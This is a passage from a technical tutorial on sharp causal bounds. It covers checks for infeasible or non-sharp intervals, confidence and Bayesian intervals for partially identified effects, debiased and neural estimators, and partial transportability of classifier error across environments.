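| Instrument, binary treatment, other variables continuous | [2.49, 3.24] | [1.40, 3.48] | unknown | 3 |

In the binary problem, the sharp bounds show that the effect is negative, but the neural interval includes zero. In the continuous problem, the neural interval is much narrower than the Autobounds interval. Autobounds had to sort the continuous variables into categories, which may have made its interval too wide. But the neural search may also have missed some extreme models, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference without knowing the sharp bounds.

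Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so an interval can have about the right width even if the search was poor. Running the search from many starting points helps, but unlike branch and bound, it does not give an outer interval.

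## Checking that a reported interval is valid and sharp

The endpoints of an interval don't show whether it is too narrow, too wide or based on assumptions that the data contradict. Readers can still catch many errors without repeating the analysis. They can check whether any model that satisfies the assumptions fits the data, whether the analyst subtracted two intervals, how the analyst used covariates, and whether some such model attains each endpoint.

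### Does any model fit the data?

If no model satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data, the identified set is empty, and the solver reports that the program is *infeasible*. Suppose the analyst of the 1,000 patients assumes no hidden confounding. Because of an earlier study, she also assumes that the drug raises the recovery rate by at most 30 percentage points. Under the first assumption, the data give an ATE of 0.42, so no model that reproduces the data satisfies both. Dropping either assumption restores a solution, but the analyst can't tell from the table which one is false.

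One of Bellot's software examples assumes that there are at most three types of people, where a type determines both the treatment a person receives and how they respond to each treatment. Everyone of the same type falls in the same cell of the treatment-outcome table. All four cells contain people, so there must be at least four types, and the optimization program is infeasible.

Infeasible programs can also refute assumptions that researchers had considered untestable. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a 2011 study of bombing in the Vietnam War and found that the exclusion restriction was incompatible with the data. The instrumental inequalities can also reveal this kind of conflict. Researchers can conclude that the exclusion restriction is false only if the rest of the diagram is right, because an instrument that shares a hidden cause with the outcome can produce the same conflict.

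The analyst can measure the size of a conflict by letting a share θ of the population violate an assumption, as in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, and raising θ until a solution appears. If the assumption is that there are no defiers, a solution appears at θ = 0.05% in the flu-shot study, so the conflict could easily be due to chance. In the invented trial where the linear program gave an ATE of exactly 0.5, no solution appears until θ reaches 50%.

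*Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) warns that false assumptions can make the identified set spuriously tight instead of empty, and that readers may mistake this for highly informative data. Suppose healthier people choose a useless drug, and the analyst assumes monotone treatment selection, which is true here, and an ATE of at least 0.40, which is false. The resulting interval, [0.40, 0.42], looks precise, but it is narrow because the assumptions almost contradict the data. If the analyst had assumed an ATE of at least 0.43, the identified set would have been empty.

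### When sampling error is to blame

A program can be infeasible even if every assumption is true. In the diagram X → W → Y with X ↔ W, the outcome must be independent of the treatment given W. In a sample, treated and untreated people with the same W will almost never have exactly the same outcome rate, so a program that requires exact equality will almost always be infeasible. This problem is general because the constraints are exact identities between population probabilities, which sample proportions only approximate (*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, 2026).

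A sample can also violate an inequality by chance. In the cholestyramine trial, one instrumental inequality held only narrowly, at 0.992 against a limit of 1. If 0.992 were the true value and the 337 people were split evenly between the groups, the standard error would be about 0.03, and about 39% of repeat trials would violate the inequality.

Voronin (2025) points out in *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* that sample programs are often infeasible when the identified set is thin relative to the sampling error. Strong assumptions that narrow the bounds therefore also make them harder to estimate.

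Even a feasible sample program can give a badly wrong answer. In one of Voronin's examples, the task is to find the smallest v between −1 and 1 for which some number k satisfies

(1 + b)v ≤ k ≤ v

Such a k exists only if bv ≤ 0. The true b is 0, so v can take any value in the range, and the smallest is −1. But if the estimate of b is even slightly below zero, v can't be negative, and the estimated lower bound jumps to 0. This happens in half of all samples, whatever the sample size, and the interval then leaves out values it should contain.

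Voronin's remedy starts by replacing the constraints with penalties for violating them. Duarte and colleagues instead allow the population probabilities to differ from the sample proportions by a plausible amount. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* notes that this also works when experimental results add further constraints. If the program is still infeasible, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) computes the posterior probability that the identified set is empty and treats a high value as strong evidence against the assumptions.

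### Is the interval a difference of two intervals?

Analysts often bound the ATE by computing bounds on the two recovery rates separately and subtracting them. If the separate bounds are valid, so is the resulting interval, and Cooper and colleagues use subtraction as a cautious approximation for continuous outcomes. But the interval is sharp only if one model has both the highest treated rate and the lowest untreated rate, and another has the reverse. In Qi and Xiong's line-segment example from the first section, no pair on the segment combines an untreated mean of 0.3 with a treated mean of 0.7. Subtraction uses that combination anyway, so its upper endpoint is 0.4 instead of 0.2.

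Qi and Xiong ask when subtraction is safe if the data come from several environments, such as hospitals. They assume that the hospitals' patients have the same mix of response types, but that doctors may choose whom to treat differently. At each hospital, the treatment probability for every response type must lie between two limits, ℓ and u. Both limits are strictly between 0 and 1, and the hospital's overall treatment rate is strictly between them. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome and at least two hospitals, they prove that

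subtraction gives sharp ATE bounds for every possible set of tables if and only if ℓ and u are the same at every hospital.

The limits must be equal when expressed as probabilities. In the marginal sensitivity model, the same Λ gives different limits at hospitals with different treatment rates, so using one Λ everywhere doesn't make subtraction safe. Subtraction is always safe if the limits apply to patients grouped by one potential outcome at a time, instead of by both together.

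Subtracting sharp bounds on the separate recovery rates also gives a sharp interval for the effect when the instrument is binary and no assumption restricts who gets treated. The intersection method in the instrument section gave an interval that was too wide because its bounds on the separate recovery rates were not sharp.

### The missing corner

Let m₀ be the recovery rate if nobody took the drug, m₁ the rate if everybody did, and c the share of patients who recover either way. The drug helps a share m₁ − c and hurts a share m₀ − c, and the remaining n = 1 − m₀ − m₁ + c never recover. Each hospital's data limit c, and a pair of rates (m₀, m₁) is possible only if a single value of c satisfies every hospital's limits.

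Let s be the share of a hospital's patients who recovered. This group consists of everyone who recovers either way, the treated patients among those the drug helps, and the untreated patients among those it hurts. So

c + ℓ(m₁ − c) + (1 − u)(m₀ − c) ≤ s ≤ c + u(m₁ − c) + (1 − ℓ)(m₀ − c)

Let r be the share who either recovered without the drug or took it and did not recover. This group consists of everyone the drug hurts, the untreated patients among those who recover either way, and the treated patients among those who never recover. So

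(m₀ − c) + (1 − u)c + ℓn ≤ r ≤ (m₀ − c) + (1 − ℓ)c + un

Each of the four inequalities gives a lower or upper limit on c. If ℓ and u are the same at every hospital, comparing a lower limit from one hospital with an upper limit from another cancels either m₀ or m₁. Each comparison then restricts only one rate, so the possible pairs of rates fill a rectangle. If ℓ and u differ between hospitals, a comparison can involve both rates, which gives a sloping boundary that may cut off a corner of the rectangle.

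To test the upper endpoint for a given set of tables, we first find the sharp interval for each rate using all the hospitals together. We then substitute the lowest m₀ and the highest m₁ into the inequalities and require every response type to have a non-negative share. The upper endpoint is sharp if and only if some c satisfies all these conditions. We test the lower endpoint the same way, using the highest m₀ and the lowest m₁.

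One of Qi and Xiong's examples uses the limits for Λ = 2, which are 0.14 and 0.40 at hospital A and 0.60 and 0.86 at hospital B. The entries are out of 160 patients at each hospital:

| | Treated, recovered | Treated, did not recover | Untreated, recovered | Untreated, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 14 | 26 | 60 | 60 |
| Hospital B | 46 | 74 | 13 | 27 |

The sharp intervals are [0.438, 0.563] for m₀ and [0.335, 0.460] for m₁, and subtracting the first from the second gives an ATE in [−0.227, 0.023]. The upper endpoint requires m₀ = 0.438 and m₁ = 0.460 together. With those values, c must be at least 0.230 to fit hospital A's data and at most 0.117 to fit hospital B's, so no model has both values. Bounding the ATE directly gives [−0.224, −0.006], which shows that the drug lowers the recovery rate, whereas the interval from subtraction includes zero.

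Different limits don't always cause a problem. If half the patients in every treatment group at both hospitals had recovered, subtraction would have given the sharp interval, [−0.125, 0.125].

The practical gain in this example is small. The upper bound would rise to zero if the hospitals' mixes of response types could differ by just one patient in 160. Qi and Xiong also simulated 3,600 studies, some from this example, with up to 30,000 patients per hospital, and neither method established a negative effect in any of them.

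### How did the analyst use covariates?

The analyst can compute bounds separately for each group defined by a measured covariate, such as sex. Jonzon and colleagues distinguish three intervals for the overall ATE. One ignores the covariate, one averages the groups' bounds weighted by group size, and one is the sharp interval for a diagram that includes the covariate.

Averaging the no-assumption bounds across subgroups gives the same interval as computing them from the full table, because the endpoints are linear in the cell probabilities. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are women, and 10% of women and 50% of men either took the drug and did not recover or recovered without it. The ATE is then in [−0.10, 0.90] for women and [−0.50, 0.50] for men. These intervals average to [−0.30, 0.70], which is also the interval from the full table. The separate intervals are still useful for questions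 about women or men in particular.

Averaging instrument bounds computed within groups can give a narrower interval than pooling the data, because each bound is the largest or smallest of several expressions. Suppose a lottery decides who receives a letter about a drug's benefits and side effects. Half the patients had never heard of the drug, and the letter raises the share who take it from 20% to 80%. The other half were already keen, and the letter lowers the share who take it from 80% to 20%. In both groups, with or without the letter, 70% of those who take the drug recover, compared with 40% of those who don't.

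In the notation of the instrument section, where c is the control group and t is the group that gets the letter, two expressions matter for the lower bound:

| | t11 + c00 − 1 | c11 + t00 − 1 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of the drug | 0.04 | −0.74 | 0.04 |
| Already keen | −0.74 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All patients together | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The bounds are [0.04, 0.44] in each group, so their average is also [0.04, 0.44], which means the drug works on average. If we ignore the groups, the letter seems to have no effect on who takes the drug, and the interval widens to [−0.35, 0.65], which doesn't determine the sign of the effect.

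The gain is large here because the lower bound comes from a different expression in each group. If neither group had defiers, the first expression would give the bound in both, and averaging would change nothing. In Jonzon and colleagues' simulations with a covariate unrelated to the instrument, averaging narrowed the interval by only about 1%.

### Separate endpoints and a single model

Group bounds are *pointwise sharp* if, for each group, some model comes arbitrarily close to that group's endpoint. They are *uniformly sharp* if a single model can do this for every group at once. Jonzon and colleagues prove that the averaged bound is sharp if and only if the group bounds are uniformly sharp.

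The two clinics in the first section show the difference. The lower bound on the ATE is 0 at the clinic that treats everybody and −1 at the one that treats nobody, and each value is possible on its own. But if a coin flip assigned patients to the clinics, the ATE must be the same at both, so it can't be 0 at one and −1 at the other. Averaging the two lower bounds gives −0.50, whereas the sharp lower bound is 0.

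Whether averaging is sharp depends on what we assume about the covariate. Cooper and colleagues show that it is sharp if the covariate may affect all the other variables, none of them affects it, and the analyst assumes nothing more about it. The coin flip doesn't meet these conditions, because it affects recovery only through the treatment.

Jonzon and colleagues compared the three intervals in 100,000 simulations for each of several diagrams with an instrument. The table shows average widths relative to ignoring the covariate:

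| Role of the covariate | Averaged bounds | Sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Affects treatment and outcome, unrelated to the instrument | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Acts as a second instrument, related to the first | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Carries the instrument's whole effect on treatment | 1.05 | 0.85 |

In the last row, averaging makes the interval wider than ignoring the covariate does. People with the same covariate value are equally likely to take the treatment whatever the instrument's value, so the instrument is not useful within these groups. All the intervals contained the true effect, so averaging only reduced precision. In another example, adjusting for the covariate identifies the effect exactly, but the averaged instrument bounds usually still give a range.

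### Does a model attain each endpoint?

A *witness* is a fully specified model that satisfies the assumptions, reproduces the data and attains an endpoint. For the two hospitals, this model is a witness for the upper bound of −0.006:

| Response type | Share of patients | Treated at hospital A | Treated at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.185 | 0.143 | 0.756 |
| Helped by the drug | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.600 |
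| Hurt by the drug | 0.253 | 0.143 | 0.857 |
| Never recovers | 0.316 | 0.400 | 0.778 |

Anyone can check it with a calculator. The treatment probabilities are within the limits at both hospitals. The ATE is 0.247 − 0.253 = −0.006. The share of hospital A's patients who took the drug and recovered is 0.185 × 0.143 + 0.247 × 0.248 = 0.088, which matches 14 out of 160 up to rounding. The other cells match too.

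The witness proves that no valid upper bound is lower than −0.006. We also need to show that no compatible model has a higher ATE. Combining the two hospitals' limits on c gives m₁ ≤ 0.2313 + 0.4571m₀, and m₀ is at least 0.4375. The ATE is therefore at most 0.2313 − 0.5429 × 0.4375 = −0.006.

If a model has a value outside the reported interval, the interval is not valid. For example, the optimistic model in the first section has a value outside the range [0, 0.42], so that range is not valid.

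The model must reproduce the data exactly and satisfy every assumption. The penalised search in the previous section found a model with an ATE of 0.72, but that model did not quite fit the table. A model in which the drug and the cream have the same result for 92% of patients also fails, because it breaks the assumption that their hidden causes are independent. If no model attains the endpoint exactly, a sequence of models that come arbitrarily close to it is enough.

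Cooper and colleagues have extended autobounds to return the two extreme models. These models can also help experts see what makes an interval wide. If the models look implausible, experts may be able to justify an assumption that rules them out. Bellot's package marks an interval as "tight" if it can certify sharpness, but an unmarked interval may still be sharp.

### What no check can show

These checks cannot show that the assumptions are true. The analyst in the first section wrongly assumed no confounding and reported an effect of 0.42 for a useless drug. That result would pass every check, because the program is feasible and the model without confounding is a witness.

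The same problem can arise in a randomised study. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a 2016 study that used randomised encouragement to vote as an instrument to test whether voting is habit-forming. The study's main conclusion, that voting is a habit, depends on the encouragement having no direct effect on later voting. If even a slight direct effect is possible, the data no longer support that conclusion. Deciding whether to allow for such an effect requires knowing how the campaign affected people, which can't be learned from turnout records alone.

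## Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

With only 1,000 patients, the cells of the drug table are estimates of the population's proportions, so the endpoints −0.30 and 0.70 are estimates too. The upper endpoint is the share of patients who either took the drug and recovered or did neither. Its standard error is that of any sample proportion of 0.70:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.0145

The lower endpoint equals the upper endpoint minus 1 in every sample, so the two have the same standard error. A larger study would shrink this error, but the endpoints would still be 1 apart.

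### Covering the true effect or the whole set

A 95% confidence interval can be designed to contain either the true effect in at least 95% of samples or the whole identified set in 95% of samples.

| Target | Margin at each end | 95% interval for the ATE |
|---|---|---|
| The true effect | 1.645 × 0.0145 = 0.024 | [−0.324, 0.724] |
| The whole identified set | 1.96 × 0.0145 = 0.028 | [−0.328, 0.728] |

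Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed the first kind of interval and explained why it can be narrower. The true effect can be close to at most one endpoint. Suppose it is at the lower endpoint, −0.30. The interval then misses it only if the estimated lower endpoint is too high by more than the margin. The upper endpoint is 69 standard errors away, so sampling error there doesn't matter. The whole 5% risk of error can therefore be allotted to the lower side, which gives a multiplier of 1.645. An effect in the middle of the set, such as 0.20, is almost certain to be inside the interval.

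To cover the whole set, the interval must contain both endpoints. With the smaller margin, the interval would miss the lower endpoint in 5% of samples and the upper one in another 5%, so it would cover the set only 90% of the time.

Imbens and Manski say that the choice depends on the application. Someone who wants to know the drug's effect needs only the narrower interval, while the wider one suits a reader who wants to know every effect that unlimited data could not rule out. Here their widths differ by less than 0.01, which hardly matters next to a width of 1.

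Both intervals use the bell curve as an approximation. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) describes a method that guarantees coverage at every sample size. The method divides the permitted error among the observed probabilities, computes an exact interval for each, and then optimises over all probabilities inside those intervals. For the four cells of the drug table, this gives about [−0.36, 0.75], which is wider because the method allows all four cells to be off in the worst direction at once.

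### When the set is nearly a point

The smaller multiplier gives too little coverage when the identified set is very narrow. Suppose researchers give the drug to a random sample of 1,000 patients and lose track of two of them. Of the rest, 499 recover and 499 don't. The recovery rate with the drug is between 0.499 and 0.501, and each endpoint has a standard error of 0.0158. The endpoints are so close together that an error in either direction can make the confidence interval miss the true rate. With a multiplier of 1.645, coverage is about 91%, and it falls towards 90% as the set shrinks to a point.

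The interval would also be narrower (0.054 wide) than the usual interval with no missing patients (0.062 wide), so losing two patients would seem to make the study more precise.

Imbens and Manski correct this by letting the multiplier C depend on the estimated width of the set, Δ, and the larger of the two standard errors, σ. They choose C so that

Φ(C + Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The multiplier changes smoothly between the two cases:

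| Width of the set in standard errors | C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 69 (the drug table) | 1.64 |

The correction therefore matters only for sets narrower than about two standard errors. Few of the intervals in the earlier sections are that narrow, but a trial with almost perfect compliance could produce one.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's proof implicitly assumes that the error in the estimated width vanishes unusually fast as the true width approaches zero. This holds when the width comes from missing patients, because a study that loses no patients has an estimated width of exactly zero. It can fail when the two endpoints are estimated separately, and the estimates may even cross. Stoye's alternative treats very small estimated widths as zero when choosing the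 multipliers, which makes the interval somewhat wider. If the estimated upper endpoint is far enough below the lower one, his interval is empty, which is evidence against the assumptions behind the bounds.

### The largest of several estimates

The endpoints for the drug table are sums of cells, so their estimates are right on average. Many other bounds, such as those that use an instrument, are the largest or smallest of several expressions, so the estimated interval tends to be too narrow.

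Suppose a lottery puts 100 patients in each of two groups but has no effect on anything, so both groups follow the drug table. To bound the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, an analyst intersects the two groups' intervals. The lower bound is the larger of the two shares who took the drug and recovered. Both shares are 0.30 in the population, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.046. Each estimate averages 0.30, but the larger of the two averages 0.326 because the maximum selects whichever came out higher by chance. The estimated upper bound is the smaller of two estimates, so it averages 0.883 instead of 0.90.

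| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Average estimate | 0.326 | 0.883 |
| Average estimate after correction | 0.301 | 0.899 |

The bias grows with the number of expressions. If eight expressions all had a true value of 0.30 and their estimates were independent with the same standard error, the largest estimate would average 0.365. A larger sample reduces the bias, but only as fast as it reduces the standard error, so the bias can still make a confidence interval unreliable in a large study.

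Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, correct each expression for its imprecision before taking the maximum or minimum:

lower bound = max over j of { estimate_j − k × standard error_j }

upper bound = min over j of { estimate_j + k × standard error_j }

The same formulas give a corrected estimate or a confidence interval, depending on k. For the corrected estimate, they choose k so that the estimated lower bound falls below its true value, and the estimated upper bound above its true value, each at least half the time. They call such estimates *half-median-unbiased*. In the lottery example, k is 0.545, which produces the last row of the table. Without the correction, the estimated lower bound is too high in 75% of samples. They settle for this property because an estimator that is right on average for every population is generally impossible when a bound is a maximum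 or minimum.

The correction also keeps a noisy expression from determining the bound by chance. Suppose one group of 20 patients gives a lower limit of 0.35, and another of 1,000 gives 0.31. The uncorrected bound would be 0.35. Subtracting 0.545 standard errors from each lowers the limits to 0.292 and 0.302, so the larger group determines the bound.

*Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out that picking the largest estimate and reporting its standard error ignores the uncertainty in the other expressions, any of which might be the true maximum. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the patients and recalculates the bound each time, is unreliable for a related reason. If the two groups have sample shares of 0.33 and 0.28, the resamples are centred on a gap of 0.05 that doesn't exist in the population. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification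 and Inference with Missing Data* warns that the bootstrap is also unreliable for bounds from linear programs, whose optimal values can jump, as in Voronin's example.

### Covariates and machine-learned models

With many covariates, or continuous ones such as age, analysts can't make a table for every group. They need models that predict the cell probabilities for each person, and often the probability of treatment or of assignment to each group. Machine learning can fit flexible models, but it usually smooths or shrinks its predictions. If an analyst plugs these predictions directly into a formula for the bounds, the errors in them carry over to the endpoints.

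*Debiasing* uses the prediction errors in the data to correct the estimate. Take one ingredient of the instrument bounds, the share who would take the drug and recover if everyone were assigned to the drug group. Let m(W) be a model's prediction of this share for people with covariates W, and λ(W) a model's prediction of their chance of assignment to the drug group. Let R be 1 for a patient who took the drug and recovered and 0 otherwise. The debiased estimate is the average over all patients of

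m(W) + [Z/λ(W)] × (R − m(W))

The second term is zero for the control group. For the drug group, it measures how far the prediction was off, and dividing by λ(W) makes these patients stand for everyone with the same covariates. The remaining bias is the average of

(m − true m) × (1 − true λ/λ)

Because the two errors multiply, a small error in either model has little effect if the other is nearly right. Suppose the true share is 0.30 and the model predicts 0.35, while the true chance of assignment is 0.50 and the model predicts 0.55. The plug-in estimate is off by 0.05, and the debiased one by less than 0.005. If a lottery fixed the chance of assignment and the analyst uses its known value, the bias disappears even if m(W) is badly wrong. Analysts also fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, because an overfitted model's errors look too small on the patients used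 to fit it.

The maximum is a further difficulty because different expressions can give the bound for different people. In *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2023) estimate which of Balke and Pearl's eight expressions is largest for each person, then average the debiased values. Choosing the wrong expression does little harm if it is nearly as large as the right one. Their *margin condition* limits how many people have largest expressions that are nearly equal. Under this condition, and with good enough models, the error of the estimated bound shrinks at the usual rate, halving when the sample quadruples. Their second estimator replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations. It doesn't need the margin condition, but it gives somewhat wider bounds.

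They illustrate the gain with an invented trial in which two covariates determine who complies. The true ATE is 0.092. The population bounds are [−0.074, 0.236] without the covariates and [0.0835, 0.0935] with them. In one simulated sample of 5,000 people, their method gave a narrow 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. They acknowledge that the example is extreme. Its covariates account for all the confounding, so ordinary adjustment would identify the effect exactly.

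*Adaptive Estimation of Aggregated Values of Conditional Linear Programs* (2026) extends debiasing to bounds that have no formula, so a solver must find the optimum at each covariate value. The method also requires a margin condition.

Debiasing protects the estimate from modest errors in the fitted models, but it can't make an invalid instrument valid or uninformative bounds informative. For example, Jung and Kang built a debiased estimator for their divergence bounds, but those bounds are still infinitely wide when outcomes have no maximum.

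### Bayesian intervals and the prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over causal models and updates it with the data. The prior's influence normally fades as the sample grows if the effect is identified. When the effect is only partially identified, the data determine the endpoints, but the distribution between them depends on the prior however many patients there are. This is because all compatible models give the data the same probability, so the data can't change their relative plausibility.

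Each cell of the drug table mixes two kinds of patient. Among patients who recovered without the drug, let a be the share who would also have recovered with it, and let b be the same share among those who did not recover without it. Let c be the share of treated patients who recovered and would have recovered anyway, and d the share of treated patients who did not recover but would have done so without the drug. With unlimited data,

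ATE = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.40b − 0.30c − 0.10d

and nothing in the data restricts a, b, c or d. Suppose the prior on the shares of the eight response types is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard prior for proportions that add up to 1. Its weights act like a number of imaginary patients of each type. With a weight of 1 for every type, each of the four unknowns is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A *95% credible interval*, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, is then about [−0.10, 0.50]. With a weight of 5, it is about [0.04, 0.36]. The second analyst would conclude that the drug probably works, although the model with the useless drug fits the data perfectly.

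Both credible intervals lie strictly inside the sharp bounds, [−0.30, 0.70]. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this is typical in large samples, where credible sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set and confidence sets extend beyond it. They recommend reporting the estimated identified set and the prior within it alongside any credible set.

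Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, avoid the problem by putting no prior on the effect. They compute a posterior only for quantities the data determine, such as the cell probabilities. Each draw of the cell probabilities gives a pair of sharp bounds, so the draws together give a posterior distribution over identified sets. This distribution can be used to compute the probability that the whole set is above zero, or that the set contains a particular effect. For the drug table, the interval that contains the whole set with 95% posterior probability is about [−0.328, 0.728], the same as the confidence interval for the set. Kline and Tamer prove that the two kinds of interval agree in large samples under certain conditions, although the agreement may not hold uniformly across all populations.

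### Sampling compatible models

Zhang and colleagues use a *Gibbs sampler* to draw canonical models, the models with finitely many response types, from their posterior distribution. For the drug table, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the population shares of the eight types.
2. Assign each patient to one of the types that fit their record, with probabilities proportional to the current shares. A treated patient who recovered must be either someone the drug helps or someone who always recovers.
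3. Count the patients of each type, add the prior weights, and draw new shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
4. Compute the query from the new shares, and repeat from step 2.

With several hidden causes, the sampler also draws how each variable responds to them. A second version assigns each patient a type based on the other patients' types and draws the shares only at the end, which is faster when there are very many types.

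Zhang and colleagues report the range of at least 4,000 draws as an approximate 100% credible interval, and say that the exact interval converges to the sharp bounds as the sample grows. Taken literally, the convergence claim is wrong for the priors they use. With any finite sample, every possible value keeps some posterior probability, so an exact 100% interval for a recovery rate is always [0, 1]. The claim holds if the sample grows first and the credible level then rises towards 100%.

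A limited number of draws can make the range too narrow. To reach an ATE near −0.30, a draw needs a and b near 0 and c and d near 1. With prior weights of 1 and unlimited data, 4,000 independent draws would typically range only from about −0.24 to 0.64. The share of patients the drug helps depends on only two of the unknowns, so the draws would get within about 0.01 of its bounds. This may help explain why the sampler's range matched the sharp interval, [0, 0.6775], when Zhang and colleagues tested it on that query with 1,000 observations.

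### A network trained in advance

The Gibbs sampler must run again for every dataset. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) instead trains a neural network once and then applies it to new datasets. The training program draws a random causal diagram and random shares for the response types, generates a dataset from that model, and calculates the true answer to a causal query. The network receives the dataset and the query, and learns to predict which of 50 equal intervals between 0 and 1 contains the answer. With enough training, its predictions approximate the posterior distribution under the prior that generated the models.

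The network is a small transformer with three blocks. Each block first compares the observations of a variable with one another, then compares the variables. Training took 3,000 steps, each with 16 datasets and 250 queries per dataset.

Bellot and Dhir compared the network with the Gibbs sampler on systems of two binary variables, and on the instrument diagram with three. The results are averages over 100 runs:

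| System and sample size | Gibbs width | Network width | Gibbs time | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, 10 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1,053 ms | 4 ms |
| Two variables, 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1,521 ms | 25 ms |
| Instrument, 10 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 823 ms | 2 ms |
| Instrument, 400 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1,062 ms | 18 ms |

At 400 samples, the network was about 60 times as fast as the sampler, not counting training. The sampler needs a diagram as input, so in the two-variable test it had to run for every possible diagram. But the network was also about 60 times as fast in the instrument test, where the diagram was fixed. This speed could matter for large systems, where computing sharp bounds is slow. For the systems in these tests, exact formulas already exist and take almost no time.

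Bellot and Dhir present a theorem that a 95% credible set for the query contains the whole identified set in 95% of large samples. This is hard to accept because it contradicts both Moon and Schorfheide's result and Bellot and Dhir's own first theorem, under which the network's distribution converges to the prior restricted to compatible models. For the drug table, with the diagram fixed and prior weights of 1, the 95% credible interval for P(Y_1=1) converges to about [0.36, 0.84]. The sharp interval is [0.30, 0.90], so the probability that the credible interval covers all of it goes to zero as the sample grows.

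The proof misapplies Kline and Tamer's theorem, which concerns a credible set for the identified set. Such a set must contain both endpoints of the identified set with 95% posterior probability. Bellot and Dhir apply the theorem to a credible set for the query, which only has to contain 95% of the possible answers. The two requirements coincide when the data identify the query exactly, but not in general.

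In the instrument test with 400 samples, the network's 95% intervals had a coverage of 0.985, but the paper doesn't define coverage. If it means how often the intervals contain the true answer, a high figure is expected even when they omit part of the identified set. This is because a correct 95% credible interval contains the true answer in about 95% of cases when the test models come from the same prior as the training models. To support the theorem, the test would have to measure how often the intervals contain both sharp endpoints.

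## Bounding performance and behaviour in a new environment

A prediction rule often has to work in an environment other than the one its data came from. For example, a hospital may want to use a rule based on records from another hospital, whose doctors treat different kinds of patients. We can bound the rule's error rate in the new environment by applying the definition from the first section to sets of models instead of single models. Each set has one model for every *source* environment, where we have data, and one for the *target* environment, where we don't. A set is compatible if each source model reproduces the data from its environment and shares with the target model every mechanism that we assume is unchanged. The sharp bounds are the smallest and largest error rates in the target across all compatible sets.

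In the drug table, suppose the rule predicts recovery for patients who took the drug and no recovery for the others. It is wrong for the 10% who took the drug and did not recover and for the 20% who recovered without it, so its error rate is 30%. At a second hospital, the patients have the same hidden factors and respond to the drug in the same way, but different patients may get it.

Without hidden confounding, the rule is wrong for 25% of treated patients and 33% of untreated ones at either hospital, so its error rate at the second is between 25% and 33%. With hidden confounding, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the model where healthier people choose a useless drug, half the patients always recover and half never do. The rule is always wrong if the second hospital treats exactly the patients who never recover, and always right if it treats exactly those who always recover.

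The recovery rate if everyone took the drug has the same sharp interval, [0.30, 0.90], at both hospitals, because the intervention replaces the only mechanism that differs between them.

### Selection diagrams

A *selection diagram* shows which mechanisms may differ between a source and the target. It adds a node S to the causal diagram, with an arrow from S to each variable whose function or hidden factors may differ. For the two hospitals, the diagram is S → X → Y together with X ↔ Y. The missing arrow from S to Y represents the assumption that patients respond to the drug the same way at both hospitals.

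A query is *transportable* if it has the same value in every compatible set of models. A query can be transportable even if no source resembles the target as a whole. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the query is the effect of setting a variable A on an outcome Y in the target. The first source has only observational data, but its mechanism for another variable, C, is the same as the target's. The second source has a different mechanism for C, but its experiments set both A and C, so this difference doesn't affect their results. Combining C's mechanism from the first source with the experimental results from the second gives the exact effect in the target.

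When compatible sets disagree, we can only bound the query. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) call this *partial transportability* and use it to find the highest error rate a classifier could have in the target. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies the same idea to causal effects, with an algorithm that returns formulas for valid bounds.

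### Three classifiers

One of Jalaldoust and colleagues' examples has ten binary causes of a label Y. The label is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden factor flips it in 20% of cases. A measured variable W records the hidden factor, with some errors. Another measured variable, Z, copies Y with probability 0.9 and W otherwise. The environments differ in how common the causes are and in how often W is wrong, which is 1% of the time in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. They report these error rates:

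| What the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the lowest source error is the first, which does worst in the target. A common remedy is to predict from the direct causes alone, which gives a stable but mediocre error of 20%. The third classifier does better, even though Z is an effect of Y, because the mechanism that produces Z does not change.

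The table covers only one possible target, but in this example we can work out the worst case by hand. The first classifier is wrong whenever W is wrong, so its error rate reaches 100% if W always records the opposite of the hidden factor. The second classifier's error rate stays at 20%. The third can be wrong only when Z copies W, so its error rate is at most 10%, which it reaches if W always differs from Y.

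### Two sources, each with half of the answer

The next example uses the drug diagram (X → Y and X ↔ Y) and two sources. The first source shares the mechanism for Y with the target, and the second shares the mechanism for X. The classifier predicts that Y is the opposite of X. Jalaldoust and colleagues report error rates of about 11% and 6% in the sources, although their formulas imply 9.5% and 5.5%.

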